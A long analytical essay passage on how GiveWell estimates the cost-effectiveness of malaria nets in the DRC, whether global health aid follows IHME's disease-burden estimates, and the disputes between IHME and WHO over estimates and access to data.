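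The evidence that nets raise incomes is much weaker than the evidence that they save lives. Two studies found that past campaigns to eradicate malaria led to higher incomes in the long run, presumably because malaria harms children's development. In its 2023 report, GiveWell cuts the studies' combined estimate by 70% because of doubts about the estimate's quality. Even so, higher incomes make up 21% of the benefits in the Ituri model. Leaving them out would reduce the result from 16x to about 13x. If the Ituri model uses the same discount, taking the studies at face value would raise it to about 24x.

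GiveWell has since checked its estimate of how well nets work against a 2023–24 household survey in the DRC. Provinces hold their net campaigns at different times, so its researchers could compare children born just after a campaign with children born just before one. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that child mortality was 16% lower among those born in the year after a campaign, which is close to the fall of at most about 14% that the model implies for such areas. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this comparison alone can't rule out that the nets had no effect. The evidence is stronger when all the groups born after a campaign are combined. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

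### Moral weights

In the Ituri model, 63% of the benefit comes from averting young children's deaths, 17% from averting older people's deaths, and the rest from income. To add these together, GiveWell uses *moral weights*, which no trial could confirm or refute. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. In the 2023 nets model, averting a malaria death in a child under five is worth 116 units, and averting the death of someone older is worth 73.

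One of the first sets of weights came from GiveWell's staff. According to *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, by the research organisation IDinsight, staff could rely on their own moral reasoning or on evidence about what other people value. In 2019 GiveWell paid IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents put a higher value on averting deaths, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell's staff did. They also valued children's lives much more highly than adults'. GiveWell combined the survey with its other work and chose to value averting a death 100 times as much as doubling someone's consumption for a year. This ratio is still the basis of its weights.

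GiveWell has also asked its donors about moral weights. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that they were typically hesitant to answer and preferred to defer to GiveWell's conclusions. Donors who deferred were relying on GiveWell for value judgments as well as facts. GiveWell later got donors to compare deaths at different ages and combined their answers with the IDinsight results and an approximation of its staff's views.

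A single survey in two countries is weak evidence for weights that GiveWell applies in many more countries. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) describes a $299,083 grant for new research, which GiveWell made partly because it thinks it should revisit the weights. A change might not matter much for nets. Halving the weight on young children's deaths and keeping the others the same would reduce the estimate for Ituri from 16x to about 11x. A change could matter more when GiveWell compares a programme that saves lives with one that raises incomes.

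### The comparison with cash

GiveWell's benchmark is the good done by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day, counting only the increase in what they consume. GiveWell (2026) puts this at about 0.003 units of value per dollar, so one unit costs a little over $300.

In Ituri, averting one child's death costs $3,800 and is worth 116 units, which is about 0.03 units per dollar, or 9x. Child deaths account for 63% of the benefits, so counting the rest raises the result to about 14x. The adjustment for other benefits and downsides raises it to about 22x, and the 25% reduction for problems specific to the grantee lowers it to about 16x. Part of that reduction presumably reflects Ituri's insecurity, which limits in-person monitoring. GiveWell takes off 15% for biased monitoring there, compared with 2% in places outside the DRC.

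Without the adjustment for other benefits and downsides, the result would fall to about 10x. Moving the adjustment from one end of its range to the other has a smaller effect, changing the result only from 15x to 17x.

Before November 2025, GiveWell expressed its results as multiples of "cash", meaning the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor households money with no conditions. By then, GiveWell had concluded that this programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had previously thought. GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* says the estimate rose partly because new studies found that fewer infants died in households that received $1,000.

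If GiveWell had kept GiveDirectly as its benchmark, the 16x estimate for nets in Ituri would have become about 4x or 5x. Instead, GiveWell redefined the benchmark so that its value stayed about the same, which made old and new estimates comparable. But anyone who reads 16x as "sixteen times as good as GiveDirectly" will overestimate the advantage of nets by a factor of three or four. GiveDirectly's own higher estimate, 3x to 4x, is still below GiveWell's funding bar. GiveDirectly (2024) notes that GiveWell has not directed funds to its programme since 2015.

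### What other funders would have done

If another funder would have paid for the nets anyway, GiveWell's money only frees that funder's money for something else. GiveWell calls this *funging*. When a grant instead draws in money from others, GiveWell calls it *leverage*.

For Ituri, GiveWell estimates a 5% chance that someone else would have paid for delivery, and reduces the result by 4% to account for this. The reduction is slightly below 5%, presumably because the other funder would spend the money it saved on something else useful. GiveWell had earlier used 15%, but lowered it after American aid cuts left the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, short of money. For Uganda in 2023, the reduction was 32%.

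In May 2026, GiveWell made its largest grant, $276 million to AMF. The grant will buy 92 million nets for the DRC but add only about 46 million to the number distributed, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026). Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. Now that AMF is buying them, GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend a similar amount on delivery alone. GiveWell therefore puts the cost of each additional net at about $6.

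GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. But GiveWell would be paying for about two-thirds of the DRC's mosquito net campaigns, and it doesn't know how other funders will react to a grant of this size. If they come to expect GiveWell's support and give less in later years, the grant will achieve less than GiveWell expects.

### The funding bar

GiveWell's funding bar was 8x in November 2025 and has been 6x since May 2026. If averting child deaths were the only benefit, 6x would mean paying up to about $6,000 per death averted, and 8x up to about $4,500. The invented charity at the start of this section, at $5,000 per death averted, would have failed the old bar but would pass now. At $10,000, it would fail both unless it had other benefits. If those benefits were as large as in Ituri, they would raise it to around 6x.

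The bar depends on how much money GiveWell expects to have. With more money it can fund programmes that it rates as less cost-effective, so it lowers the bar. One large funder can therefore change which programmes qualify, even if no one revises an estimate. Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, which in July 2026 increased its commitment for the year to $1 billion, compared with the $175 million it had planned. It said it wanted to bring GiveWell's bar closer to its own, which it puts at roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced further funding from Coefficient and acknowledged that it would make GiveWell's additional grants less cost-effective, so the bar may well fall further.

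Most of GiveWell's money goes to programmes well above the bar. GiveWell says its 2025 grants averaged 16x. Halving the estimated death rate for a programme at 16x would probably leave it above today's bar, but a programme at 7x would drop below it. So errors in burden estimates are most likely to change decisions about programmes near the bar.

### Where IHME's figures enter

The models for all four of GiveWell's top charities use GBD data. The nets model has a sheet of figures downloaded from the GBD. *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention*, GiveWell's report on a program that gives young children preventive medicine, says GiveWell relies primarily on the GBD for malaria deaths. GiveWell also uses GBD death rates to assess vitamin A supplements and New Incentives, a charity that pays families in Nigeria to have their infants vaccinated.

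In 2023 GiveWell's staff set out to find faults in their own work on these charities. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* concludes that they had taken burden data "too much at face value". *Guidance on Burden* (2025) says that GiveWell had relied primarily on a single source, usually IHME, "for consistency and convenience".

Some estimates differed greatly between sources. UN estimates of maternal deaths in Nigeria were about 3.5 times as high as IHME's. In Chad, IHME estimated that malaria killed 0.69% of children before the age of five, while a UN group estimated about 1.6%. After taking the UN figure into account, GiveWell raised its estimate of malaria deaths in Chad by about 70%. It then made grants of $25 million for nets and $3 million for preventive medicine there, which it says it probably wouldn't have made otherwise.

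The change also led GiveWell not to renew a net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra, after it found that it had overestimated the disease burden there. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that using several sources led to about $34 million in extra grants in 2024 and prevented about $14 million in others. Together these equal about 14% of the roughly $340 million that GiveWell granted that year. The estimate is GiveWell's own, and nobody can observe which grants it would have made otherwise. Still, these specific decisions are good evidence that the choice of burden estimate affects where money goes.

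GiveWell now gives similar weight to IHME, the UN group and good household surveys. For the $276 million grant, it averaged three estimates of the share of children in the DRC who die before age five: 6.8% from IHME's GBD, 9.0% from the UN group and 9.3% from a survey, which gave 8.4%. Using only the GBD figure would have lowered the result from 16x to about 13x, still well above the bar, so IHME's estimate mattered much less here than in Chad.

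Averaging the three sources gives less assurance than averaging three independent estimates would, because IHME and the UN group both rely largely on household surveys and can share the same errors. GiveWell suggests giving a recent survey its own weight if neither model has used it yet, which at least avoids counting the same survey twice. It also finds IHME's method hard to follow and says it can't tell exactly how each data source affects the final estimate.

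GiveWell uses its own judgment to adjust the data on causes of death. It attributes 35.5% of young children's deaths in the DRC directly to malaria. For each of these, it adds 0.569 deaths that malaria contributed to but that the data attribute to something else, which brings the total to 56%. It does this because malaria programmes often reduce child deaths by more than the recorded malaria deaths can explain. In Sierra Leone, where conditions are similar, researchers tested tissue from 294 children who had died and found that malaria had contributed to 43% of the deaths. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* calls this broadly similar to its own estimate. The finding supports the view that malaria is a major killer, but if 43% were also right for the DRC, GiveWell's estimate would be about 30% too high.

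### How far GiveWell trusts the model

GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness analyses the most important input into its grant decisions, but describes the numbers as "extremely rough" and advises readers not to take them literally. It uses the models mainly to decide whether a programme is above its funding bar, and they are not designed to rank the programmes that pass. When estimates are close, it relies heavily on other considerations, such as a charity's track record. GiveWell (2025) and the 2026 version describe this policy in almost the same words.

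GiveWell now checks its models more than it did in 2023. In its 2023 report on nets, it admitted that it had spent far less time on perspectives outside the model than on the model itself, and had focused less on whether its past predictions came true. In December 2024 it still hadn't followed up most of its grants to AMF in any depth. Before making the $276 million grant, it examined an earlier grant to AMF in the DRC and spoke to local doctors about how many children malaria kills. Its staff also spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before.

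The best guess for the $276 million grant is 16x, with a range from 5.4x to 20.8x. The lower end is below the bar of 6x, but GiveWell was comfortable with that, partly for reasons outside the model, including AMF's record in the DRC and its broad agreement with GiveWell about cost-effectiveness. It is sensible for a funder to care about this agreement, because a charity that looks for low prices and works where malaria is worst will probably achieve more per dollar. But it also means GiveWell is selecting a charity partly because it already agrees with GiveWell's approach.

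## Does aid follow the burden estimates?

GiveWell directs a few hundred million dollars a year, while governments, international funds and large foundations spent about $34.6 billion on aid for particular diseases in 2022. If these donors use burden estimates to set priorities, their spending should roughly match the distribution of DALYs. Researchers call this match *aid–burden alignment* and measure it across diseases and across countries.

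The broadest study, *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* (Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues, 2026), covers 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022. The data come from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development database to which donors report their spending. A language model used each project's description to sort it into 17 disease categories from the GBD. About 320,000 projects, which had received $332 billion, fitted at least one category. If a project covered two diseases, the researchers split its money equally between them. The model's overall accuracy was 91% on 2,060 projects that the researchers had labelled by hand.

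### Which diseases get the money

The table compares each category's share of the global burden with its share of the aid.

| | Share of burden | Share of aid |
|---|---|---|
| HIV and other sexually transmitted infections | 6% | 34% |
| Malaria and neglected tropical diseases | 5% | 12% |
| Nutritional deficiencies | 3% | 12% |
| Heart disease and stroke | 17% | under 1% |
| Cancer | 10% | under 1% |
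| Mental disorders | 6% | under 1% |
| All non-communicable diseases | 59.5% | 2.5% |

Per DALY, HIV and other sexually transmitted infections received about 135 times as much aid as non-communicable diseases. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the $332 billion excludes projects that the model classed as general health. A new clinic, for example, treats people with diabetes even if the project description never mentions it.

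The gap between aid and burden is just as wide without rich countries, which get no aid but add a lot of heart disease and cancer to the global burden shares. A *Correction* (2017) to a study of aid for mental health gives figures for low- and middle-income countries only. In 2013 these countries received $144 in aid for each DALY lost to HIV, between $32 and $48 for malaria, tuberculosis and maternal and newborn health, and well under $1 for non-communicable diseases.

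Earlier studies found similar gaps, including among infectious diseases. *One step forward, one step sideways?* cites Shiffman's calculation of what 42 donors gave for 20 infectious diseases between 1996 and 2003. Polio received almost $2,500 a year per DALY, and acute respiratory infections received $0.58.

*The relationship between burden of childhood disease and foreign aid* (Bavinger, Wise and Bendavid, 2017) compares aid with WHO's estimates of disease burden in children under five. Aid increased as burden rose from low to moderate, then levelled off. Newborn conditions were the largest or second-largest cause of burden in every region, yet in 2009 they received $530 million, compared with $7.8 billion for diarrhoea. Some of that difference arises because the paper counts drinking water projects as aid for diarrhoea.

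Even WHO, which published its own burden estimates, did not spend in proportion to them. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* cites a study by Stuckler and colleagues of WHO's budget from 1994 to 2007, which found that infectious diseases received 87% of the money but caused less than 15% of the global burden. Donors are probably responsible for much of this skew. *One step forward, one step sideways?* reports that the skew was worse in voluntary contributions, which donors direct to programmes they prefer, than in WHO's regular budget.

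Gaps this large could hardly have lasted more than two decades if donors had been choosing diseases by their share of DALYs. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that the global burden of disease plays "only a modest part" in donors' priorities, which seems right for their choice of diseases.

### Where the money for each disease goes

Once donors decide to fund a disease, they mostly send the money to countries where the disease burden is high. For each disease, Stürenburg and colleagues ranked countries by aid per person and by DALYs per person, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.71 for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections and 0.78 for malaria and neglected tropical diseases. It was 0.63 for tuberculosis and respiratory infections, excluding 2020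 and 2021, when COVID-19 aid was far larger than the rest. For a few non-communicable diseases, such as back and joint problems, countries with a higher burden tended to receive less aid.

Even for HIV, aid does not always follow burden. Among the least developed countries, the Central African Republic is at the 90th percentile for the burden of HIV and other sexually transmitted infections but only at the 52nd for aid.

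Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2022), in *Association between Development Assistance for Health and Disease Burden*, found that aid for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria came to match disease burden more closely on most measures between 2005 and 2017, after adjusting for national income. In 2017, a country with ten times as many DALYs from HIV as another received about six times as much HIV aid. Part of this reflects population, because larger countries tend to have more illness and receive more aid. The relationship was weaker when measured per person. A country with ten times another's rate of new tuberculosis cases received about 1.6 times as much tuberculosis aid.

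Kim and colleagues conclude that donors have been allocating aid according to burden, but their results for malaria are less clear. The paper reports the estimated relationship between malaria deaths and malaria aid per person in 2017 as highly significant, yet its confidence interval includes zero, so at least one of these results must be wrong. The researchers also couldn't adjust for how well each country was governed, which donors care about too.

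*Regional variation in the allocation of development assistance for health* (Hanlon, Graves and colleagues, 2014), a study from IHME, is much more critical of donors. It divided aid by DALYs for each region of the world. Between 2006 and 2010, HIV aid ranged from $174 to $749 per DALY. Malaria aid ranged from $62 to $36,030 per DALY, with the highest figure in Europe and Central Asia, which had very little malaria. The researchers concluded that donors had not been particularly sensitive to burden. They recommended that donors use the GBD, which may be sound advice, though IHME produces the GBD.

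These findings are compatible, because a rank correlation compares only the order of countries, not the amounts. Suppose three countries lose 100, 200 and 300 DALYs to a disease and receive $1,000, $2,000 and $300,000 for it. The rank correlation is 1, yet aid per DALY ranges from $10 to $1,000. Donors seem to know which countries have the most HIV and malaria, without setting aid in proportion to the burden. Hanlon and colleagues also found that the regional differences had narrowed since the early 1990s for HIV and tuberculosis but widened for malaria.

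So burden estimates match which countries get money for a disease far better than they match which diseases get money. If the estimates influence these donors, they are more likely to affect the choice of countries than the choice of diseases.

### Other explanations for a match

Donors and modellers can easily reach the same view of where a disease is worst from the same hospital reports and surveys, without either influencing the other. For example, health ministries, doctors and newspapers have said for decades that southern Africa has a lot of HIV, so a donor could know this without the GBD.

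Some of the match between aid and burden estimates may also come from the modelling. IHME uses national income as one of its covariates when predicting deaths, and donors also consider it when they choose countries. A poor country could therefore get a high burden estimate and a lot of aid because it is poor, even if no donor used the GBD. Comparing countries of similar income reduces this problem, and Stürenburg and colleagues still found a strong match for HIV within each of their three income groups.

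Baccini, Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *The Social Construction of Global Health Priorities*, argue that government donors decide which diseases to fund partly by watching other donors. An earlier version of the paper gives a possible explanation, which is that officials from different donors belong to the same networks of health experts, campaigners and international civil servants, and pick up their ideas about what matters. If so, one donor that took the burden estimates seriously could influence several others that had never read them, though priorities with no basis in the estimates could spread the same way.

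Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* (2025) describes a study that compared the topics health scientists work on with the global burden of disease. The gap between the two had narrowed since 1999, but mostly by accident. If infectious diseases decline while scientists keep studying heart disease and cancer, for example, research will match the burden better even though nobody has changed topic.

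Aid also changes the burden. Suppose a country loses 100,000 DALYs a year to HIV and receives $10 million for treatment, or $100 per DALY. If the treatment cuts the loss to 50,000, the same $10 million comes to $200 per DALY, and the country looks overfunded because the aid worked. Hanlon and colleagues suggest that some donors avoid tying aid to burden because doing so would penalize countries that succeed.

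### Good reasons for a mismatch

The polio figure is high, at $2,500 per DALY, because donors were trying to eradicate the disease. Near the end of an eradication campaign, few cases remain and the cost per remaining DALY is very high, but stopping early could let the disease return. The spending should therefore be compared with the DALYs that polio would cause if the campaign stopped, which these studies do not measure.

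The same applies, to a lesser degree, to other infections. Treating one person with HIV can protect others, while treating one person's heart disease usually doesn't. A disease with a large burden may also be expensive to prevent, and some countries can pay for their own programmes. The aid data don't include what governments and households spend, so a country that buys its own HIV drugs can look neglected when it needs less help. Stürenburg and colleagues accept all this. They use alignment to describe spending and don't claim that aid should be proportional to DALYs.

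A poor match between aid and disease burden is only weak evidence that a donor ignored the estimates. A donor that studied the GBD closely and then bought whatever prevented the most DALYs per dollar would also fail a test of whether its spending matched the burden. Still, it is hard to believe that good reasons explain a gap of 135 to 1, and Hanlon and colleagues doubted that costs and effectiveness could account for the differences they found between diseases.

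Aid sometimes changes for plainly political reasons. CIDRAP's *Reports detail scope, impact of global HIV funding cuts* says that donor governments' HIV funding fell by 25% in 2025, to $6.2 billion. The $2.1 billion drop was the same size as the American government's cut, which followed from the Trump administration's changes to foreign aid, not from a new estimate of the burden.

### When the estimate already assumes the answer

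Stéphane Helleringer, a demographer at New York University, has pointed out a more basic problem he calls "circular research". According to The Nation, a 2015 study used IHME's malaria estimates to show that an aid programme that distributes bed nets was saving lives, but those estimates rest partly on bed net coverage.

*Mortality changes after grants from the Global Fund* (Yan, Korenromp and Bendavid, 2015) compared trends in death rates before and after countries began receiving money from the Global Fund. For every extra $10 per person in malaria grants, IHME's estimate of young children's malaria deaths fell 6.9% a year faster. According to the paper, IHME uses no information about health aid in its estimates. That may be true of spending figures, but *Malaria Estimate Sausages by WHO and IHME* (Fan and Lam, 2012) lists bed net coverage among the predictors in IHME's malaria model, and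 nets are one of the main things that malaria aid buys.

A modelled estimate of deaths can fall when aid arrives, whether or not the aid prevents any deaths. Suppose a country has no death records, and the model predicts that malaria deaths fall by 1% for every two percentage points of net coverage. If aid raises coverage from 10% to 50%, the estimate falls by 20%. It would fall by the same amount if the nets were full of holes, because it is calculated from coverage rather than recorded deaths.

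Fan and Lam found that IHME's only Nigerian data on malaria deaths came from a single village, which recorded 227 infant deaths from malaria or fever in 1995. The Global Fund was founded in 2002, so the model had no Nigerian record of malaria deaths that could show whether the Fund's grants worked. Any later fall in Nigeria's estimate had to come from the model's predictors, from data on other countries or from surveys of child deaths from all causes.

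Eran Bendavid, who co-wrote the study, told *The Nation* that the criticism was "a real issue for my paper" and a growing one for the whole field. He said researchers are tempted to treat IHME's numbers as the gold standard because IHME produces so many of them for the places with the least data. He urged users to be very careful about what they infer, and thought that IHME and *The Lancet*, the journal that publishes much of its work, might be reluctant to stress the limits of the data because doing so has a downside for them. IHME would not comment on the study and said it does not police how people use its estimates.

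Randomised trials found that bed nets prevent malaria, and the circularity means that this study adds little to that evidence. But circularity may not explain the whole result. IHME has the fewest death records in sub-Saharan Africa, so a purely circular effect should be strongest there. The effect there was about half as large, at 3.6%, and no longer statistically significant.

Yan and colleagues also looked at child deaths from all causes, for which the evidence is better, and found no significant link with Global Fund money. This can't settle the matter, because if malaria caused 15% of child deaths, a 6.9% faster fall in malaria deaths would speed up the overall decline by only about 1% a year, which the study could easily have missed.

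Modellers still use net coverage as a predictor. *Indirect effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on malaria intervention coverage* describes a later model, calibrated to GBD death estimates, that used net coverage to project what would happen if the pandemic disrupted net campaigns. This was reasonable because the researchers wanted to know what followed from an assumed effect of nets. It would be a mistake to treat the output of such a model as a measurement and use it to test whether nets work.

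In studies that compare aid with burden, the same predictor could make the match look weaker than it is. If aid buys nets, and nets lower a country's estimated deaths, then countries that receive a lot of aid will have lower burden estimates than they otherwise would. The strong correlation for malaria might be even stronger without this effect.

### What happens when an estimate changes

A better test would use revisions to the estimates. Sometimes an estimate changes because the modellers changed their methods, while the disease stays much the same. If aid then moves in the same direction, the estimate probably influenced it. Each round of the GBD revises figures for about 200 countries, so a researcher could compare later aid to countries whose estimates rose with later aid to countries whose estimates fell. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

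Two large revisions to the burden estimates allow a rough check of whether aid follows them. In November 2007 UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, cut its estimate of the number of people with HIV from 39 million to 33 million. The Center for Global Development's *Do Figures Lie?* (2007) asked whether donors should spend less as a result. In Kim and colleagues' figures, HIV aid per person rose rapidly in 2007 and then stayed almost level until 2014.

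In early 2012, IHME estimated that malaria had killed 1.2 million people in 2010, almost twice WHO's figure of 655,000. Fan and Lam quote headlines saying that malaria killed twice as many people as previously thought. Malaria aid per person stayed almost level until 2014 and then fell.

Donors did not obviously respond to either revision. But they often commit money years ahead, and in 2012 they could keep using WHO's lower figure. The Center for Global Development also noted that UNAIDS had been lowering its estimates for years, so donors may have expected the 2007 cut. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much aid donors would have given if the estimates had not been revised.

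*Are donors targeting the greatest health needs?* has a stronger design, but it tests whether aid follows changes in disease itself rather than in published estimates of it. Mining increases malaria in nearby parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The study compares aid to health facilities inside mining areas with aid to neighbouring ones. It finds that the extra malaria brought only a little extra aid, which appeared to fall short of the added cost of preventing and treating the disease. One explanation the study offers is that donors have poor information about local needs. If so, better local estimates might move some money.

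The clearest case of a revised estimate changing what gets funded is GiveWell's decision to fund malaria programmes in Chad after raising its estimate of deaths there. This is one unusually numerate funder's account of its own decisions, so it is weak evidence of how a government aid agency would react.

### The Gates Foundation's own grants

One might expect the foundation that pays for most of IHME's work to follow IHME's estimates more closely than other donors do, but nobody appears to have tested this by comparing the foundation's grants with the GBD across diseases and countries. Stürenburg and colleagues use data that include the foundation's grants and only partly cover other private donors, but they don't measure alignment separately for each donor.

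*Does Global Health Funding Respond to Recipients' Needs?* comes closest to answering this question. It compares official aid and more than 2,800 private foundation grants with disease burden in 27 countries. But the paper covers 2005 to 2007, and IHME was founded in 2007, so it can't show whether IHME's estimates changed anything.

*Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* reports that, of about $9 billion in global health funding from the Gates Foundation between 1998 and 2007, more than 97% went to infectious diseases and less than 3% to chronic non-communicable ones. Aid as a whole has almost the same split. The foundation had these priorities before IHME published anything, so IHME's estimates can't have caused them, but the earlier GBD work that impressed Gates may have.

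In *Honing the Priorities and Making the Investment Case for Global Health*, Mundel (2016), writing as head of the foundation's global health division, says that the foundation uses burden estimates as a starting point. Staff begin with the diseases that matter most in poorer countries. They then compare possible products and programmes by their cost per DALY averted and their chance of technical success, and ask whether the foundation's money would fill a real gap. In 2016 they were using this method for parts of the portfolio and hoped to extend it to the rest. Mundel called it a rough guide because the underlying data were sparse. A foundation using this method could therefore rely on IHME's estimates and still spend very little on heart disease.

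IHME attributes well over half of the global burden to diseases that received less than 3% of its main funder's early global health money. That result would be surprising if the foundation had wanted an institute simply to justify what it was already doing. But the foundation's work concentrates on poor countries and young children, for whom infectious diseases matter much more, and the same estimates support that focus.

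## What happened when outsiders checked the numbers

If the Gates Foundation's interests had distorted IHME's estimates, comparing them with another group's might reveal it. WHO and its partners had estimated many of the same deaths for 2010, and the two sets of estimates differed widely. IHME estimated 1.24 million malaria deaths, while WHO estimated 655,000. For pneumonia in children under five, IHME's estimate was the lower one, at about 850,000 deaths compared with WHO's 1.4 million.

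About three-quarters of the malaria gap came from older children and adults. IHME attributed 524,000 deaths among people aged five or over to malaria, while WHO attributed about 92,000, according to Tichenor and Sridhar. Experts at a WHO meeting blamed IHME's interpretation of verbal autopsies of adults. IHME attributed more deaths from unexplained fever to malaria.

Tichenor and Sridhar suggest that the Gates Foundation's commitment to eradicating malaria may have influenced this choice, but they offer no direct evidence. The pneumonia figures count against their suggestion. The foundation also cared a great deal about childhood diseases that vaccines can prevent, yet IHME's estimate for pneumonia was the lower one. Murray understood that high numbers attract funding. The Nation quotes him accusing another researcher of inflating child mortality for that reason: "Deaths are money." By that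 logic, IHME's lower pneumonia estimate did not help its main funder's cause.

In two other disagreements, outside evidence suggests that IHME's estimates were too low. Mathers reports that IHME estimated 817,000 deaths among children aged 5 to 14 in 2010, against 1.44 million from the UN's Population Division, and that later analyses of surveys were much closer to the UN figure. IHME also estimated fewer than 200,000 cases of tuberculosis in children in 2013, although countries had reported about 350,000 to WHO the year before. Doctors may have misdiagnosed some of those, but an estimate should also include unreported cases, so it would normally be higher than the reported count. Mathers ran the rival statistics and chose these examples, so they can't show how often IHME was wrong.

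Two sets of estimates can also be close for a recent year but imply different amounts of progress. For 2008, IHME estimated 342,900 maternal deaths and the UN agencies estimated 358,000. Their figures for 1990 differed markedly, so they disagreed about how much maternal mortality had fallen, and therefore about how well the programmes of those years might have worked.

### Why the pneumonia estimates differed

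In *Deconstructing the differences*, Kovacs, Mullholland and colleagues (2015) looked for the causes of the pneumonia gap. Staff from IHME, WHO and the Gates Foundation helped write the paper, so its explanation doesn't come from only one side. WHO's figure came from a group of outside experts that WHO and UNICEF had set up in 2001.

The experts started from a higher total for child deaths from all causes, 7.6 million against IHME's 6.8 million. Applying IHME's pneumonia share to the higher total gives about 940,000 pneumonia deaths, which closes less than a fifth of the gap between the two pneumonia estimates.

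About a quarter of the gap came from newborns. Pneumonia, sepsis and meningitis are hard to tell apart in a baby a few days old. IHME estimated that the three diseases together killed 732,000 newborns, close to the WHO experts' estimate of 718,000. But IHME attributed 26% of these deaths to pneumonia, and the experts attributed 45%. Kovacs and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell which split was more accurate.

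The two groups also used different data. WHO's experts accepted death records only from countries that had low child mortality and registered more than 80% of deaths. IHME accepted records from any country if they were at least 60% complete. IHME tested several cutoffs and found they made little difference, partly because few of the countries with the most pneumonia had any such records. The choice of covariates could matter more. When WHO's experts added an adjustment for bed net coverage to their model for high-mortality countries, pneumonia's estimated share of deaths rose from 20% to 23%. The groups shared few covariates, and their estimates for single countries could differ widely. For Nigeria, IHME estimated 64,000 pneumonia deaths and WHO's experts estimated 145,000.

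The Gates Foundation needed to know how many of these deaths a vaccine could prevent, and the estimates differed even more on that. WHO's experts attributed 33% of pneumonia deaths to pneumococcus, a bacterium that has a vaccine, while IHME attributed 20%. Their pneumonia totals also differed, so the experts estimated about 412,000 pneumococcal deaths for 2011 and IHME estimated 168,000 for 2010.

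WHO's experts had relied only on vaccine trials. If vaccinated children get less pneumonia than unvaccinated ones, the difference indicates how much of it pneumococcus was causing. IHME also used 45 studies that tested sick children for germs, though it gave the trials ten times as much weight. It wanted these studies because they covered more regions, and they suggested that the causes of pneumonia vary from place to place. But such tests often miss bacteria, so they tend to understate the role of pneumococcus. The trials were limited because a handful of them had to represent the whole world.

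### The comparison that never happened

In October 2013 the Gates Foundation brought IHME, WHO's experts and other specialists together to discuss the gap. The meeting recommended that each group rerun its own model, leaving out one class of data at a time. If IHME's estimate rose sharply without the death records that WHO's experts had rejected, those records would explain much of the disagreement. If it hardly changed, the cause would be the models. IHME agreed to rerun its model this way.

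According to Mathers, who co-wrote the paper with Kovacs, nobody carried out the comparison because IHME remained unwilling to share its input data or modelling software. His is the only account of why it did not happen. IHME could presumably have run its half of the test without giving anyone access to its data or software, so confidentiality would not fully explain it.

The discussions did have some effect. In its next round of estimates, IHME changed how it assigned deaths to particular germs and began estimating how many deaths would be avoided if a germ were eliminated, which is closer to what the vaccine trials measure.

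The foundation funded most of IHME's work and had hosted the meeting, but it did not get the comparison. Either it didn't insist or IHME resisted. This makes it harder to believe that the foundation dictated IHME's methods, but it also means that a large funder with a practical need for the answer didn't get two groups of modellers to run a fairly basic check.

### Why WHO did not endorse the study

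WHO had begun as a partner in GBD 2010. In 2007, IHME and its partners set up a core team to make the scientific decisions. Nine of the team's fifteen original members came from outside IHME, including Mathers and his colleague Ties Boerma from WHO. Around 2011 and 2012, five of the outside members left. Mathers says that IHME had refused them access to the primary data and excluded them from crucial decisions about methods. He told The Nation that without the data "we couldn't put our names to the results".

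WHO's staff declined to be authors, and WHO did not endorse the results. It objected that it couldn't investigate the figures that looked wrong. But it evidently thought much of the work was good. Its Director-General welcomed the study as an unprecedented effort, and WHO went on supplying data to IHME, adopted IHME's idea of combining many models for its own estimates of homicide, and took most of its figures for years lived with disability from the GBD.

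Other researchers also had trouble getting data and code from IHME. Alkema and colleagues compared IHME's estimates of child mortality with the UN's and found that differences in data mattered more than differences in the models. They needed IHME's database to explain the gap country by country, but IHME replied that its researchers were busy with the GBD and would have no time to release the data until they had submitted their papers. Ten months after IHME had published the estimates, the data were still unavailable. Sam Clark, a demographer at Ohio State University, told The Nation that he had met years of "obfuscation" when he asked for the source code of one of IHME's tools. When GBD 2010 came out, a post on the medical blog of the publisher PLOS praised its interactive charts but complained that they did not let outsiders reanalyse the results.

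Mathers only once saw WHO's senior management give in to a government over a statistic, and the disputed figure had come from IHME. WHO had no data of its own for that country and couldn't fully defend the number.

IHME's position is partly reasonable. Governments and hospitals often supply data on the condition that recipients don't share it. IHME told The Nation that its estimates are transparent, that it publishes ranges showing how uncertain they are, and that other sources exist for nearly everything it estimates. It also argues that people tend to take a missing estimate to mean there is no problem. That is a good reason to publish a figure for a country with poor data, but it doesn't explain why colleagues who helped produce the figure couldn't see the data behind it.

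Peer review at *The Lancet* can't fully make up for this. Mathers says the journal often asks reviewers to report within a week or even days. Peter Byass, a professor of global health, pointed out that nobody will find a mistake on page 3,556 of a 5,000-page appendix. Richard Horton, the journal's editor, answers that reviewers have ample time, that the papers go through extensive revision, and that publication holds IHME to account because scientists can write in to disagree. He also relies on IHME's thousands of collaborators to check the work. Mathers calls them "window dressing", because a collaborator may receive a draft and never read it. Even a diligent reviewer could only judge whether the methods sound sensible and the results look plausible, and finding a faulty dataset requires opening it.

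### New reporting rules

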